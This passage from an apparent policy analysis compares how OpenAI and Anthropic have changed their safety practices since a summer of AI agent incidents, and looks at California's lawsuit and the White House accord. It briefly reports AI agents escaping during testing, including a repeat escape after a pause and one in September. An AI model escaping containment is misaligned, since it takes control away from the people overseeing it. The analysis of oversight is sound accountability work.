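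Their account is plausible, because people who joined a successful company may have learned different assumptions from those who joined a small group worried about catastrophe. But five people are too few to represent 5,000, and people who have left may be more critical than those who stayed. Anthropic could respond better with a safety climate survey comparing recent recruits with early staff than with a spokesperson's statement.

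Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Nolan also reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale, against using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. The protesters object to what Anthropic is building, and would still object if its staff reported every near miss.

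### The results so far

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped work at real cost | Yes, more than once, though an agent escaped again after the first pause | Yes, but it had made similar stops before July | None published for either |
| Moved money and staff | It promises more but gives no figures | It moved about 150 engineers, temporarily and before July | None published for either |
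| Employees can object safely | Doubtful since the dismissals | Unknown | Nobody independent has ruled on the dismissals |
| Outsiders can check | Only on narrow questions | More fully, with heavy redactions | The assessors have described their own terms |
| Survived a commercial conflict | One good sign, the shelved model | One good sign, the six-week delay | Both decisions are public, but their costs aren't |

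Anthropic does better than OpenAI on outside checking, but the two companies are closer on stopping work. OpenAI has changed its behaviour more visibly since July, partly because it had more to correct.

There is too little evidence to judge whether Google or Meta has changed. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but Meta made that decision by itself and nobody outside the company has confirmed the reason. Before the summer's incidents, both companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and approving what it could disclose. AIWI noted in an undated comparison that neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published a whistleblowing policy.

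### What a court could force and the White House accord can't

California's lawsuit could lead to answers to questions that OpenAI has left open. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company has withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over those details and its internal messages from the days around the early warnings.

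If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI could be punished for disobeying that order, whereas it can rewrite its own action plan whenever it likes. The court could require test records, set conditions for restarting a test after an escape, or appoint an independent monitor to check compliance, as happened at Siemens. The state is not known to have requested any of these measures. A settlement could include similar terms much sooner.

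The case has limits, though. California first has to prove its claims, and an order would bind only OpenAI, although its competitors would study it. The state's financial interest in the industry could also make politicians reluctant to push too hard. The L.A. Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls and independent auditors or evaluators. No one can use the accord to compel a company to hand over its messages or to punish a company that breaks its promises.

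The accord may make a weak assessment look sufficient. OpenAI presented its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord and, as Zvi noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge. It may well be keeping the accord, since six weeks with an assessor it chose still counts as an independent assessment. Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a voluntary agreement leaves that to negotiation. A law could instead set the minimum access and let someone other than the company choose the assessor.

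### Too early to tell

Less than six months have passed since the Hugging Face attack. BP and Boeing each had a second failure about five years after the first, and NASA had one after 17. Five months after Challenger, nobody could have known whether NASA's reforms would last, because the shuttles weren't flying. But OpenAI's models have been running for most of the time since July, so problems may show up sooner, as the September escape already has.

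More evidence will arrive soon. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, and Apollo's four months of work will probably finish in the spring. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release models. If OpenAI allows that, an outsider will be able to see for the first time whether a bad result delays a launch. If OpenAI narrows the assessment or postpones it until after a share sale, investors and the public should ask why.
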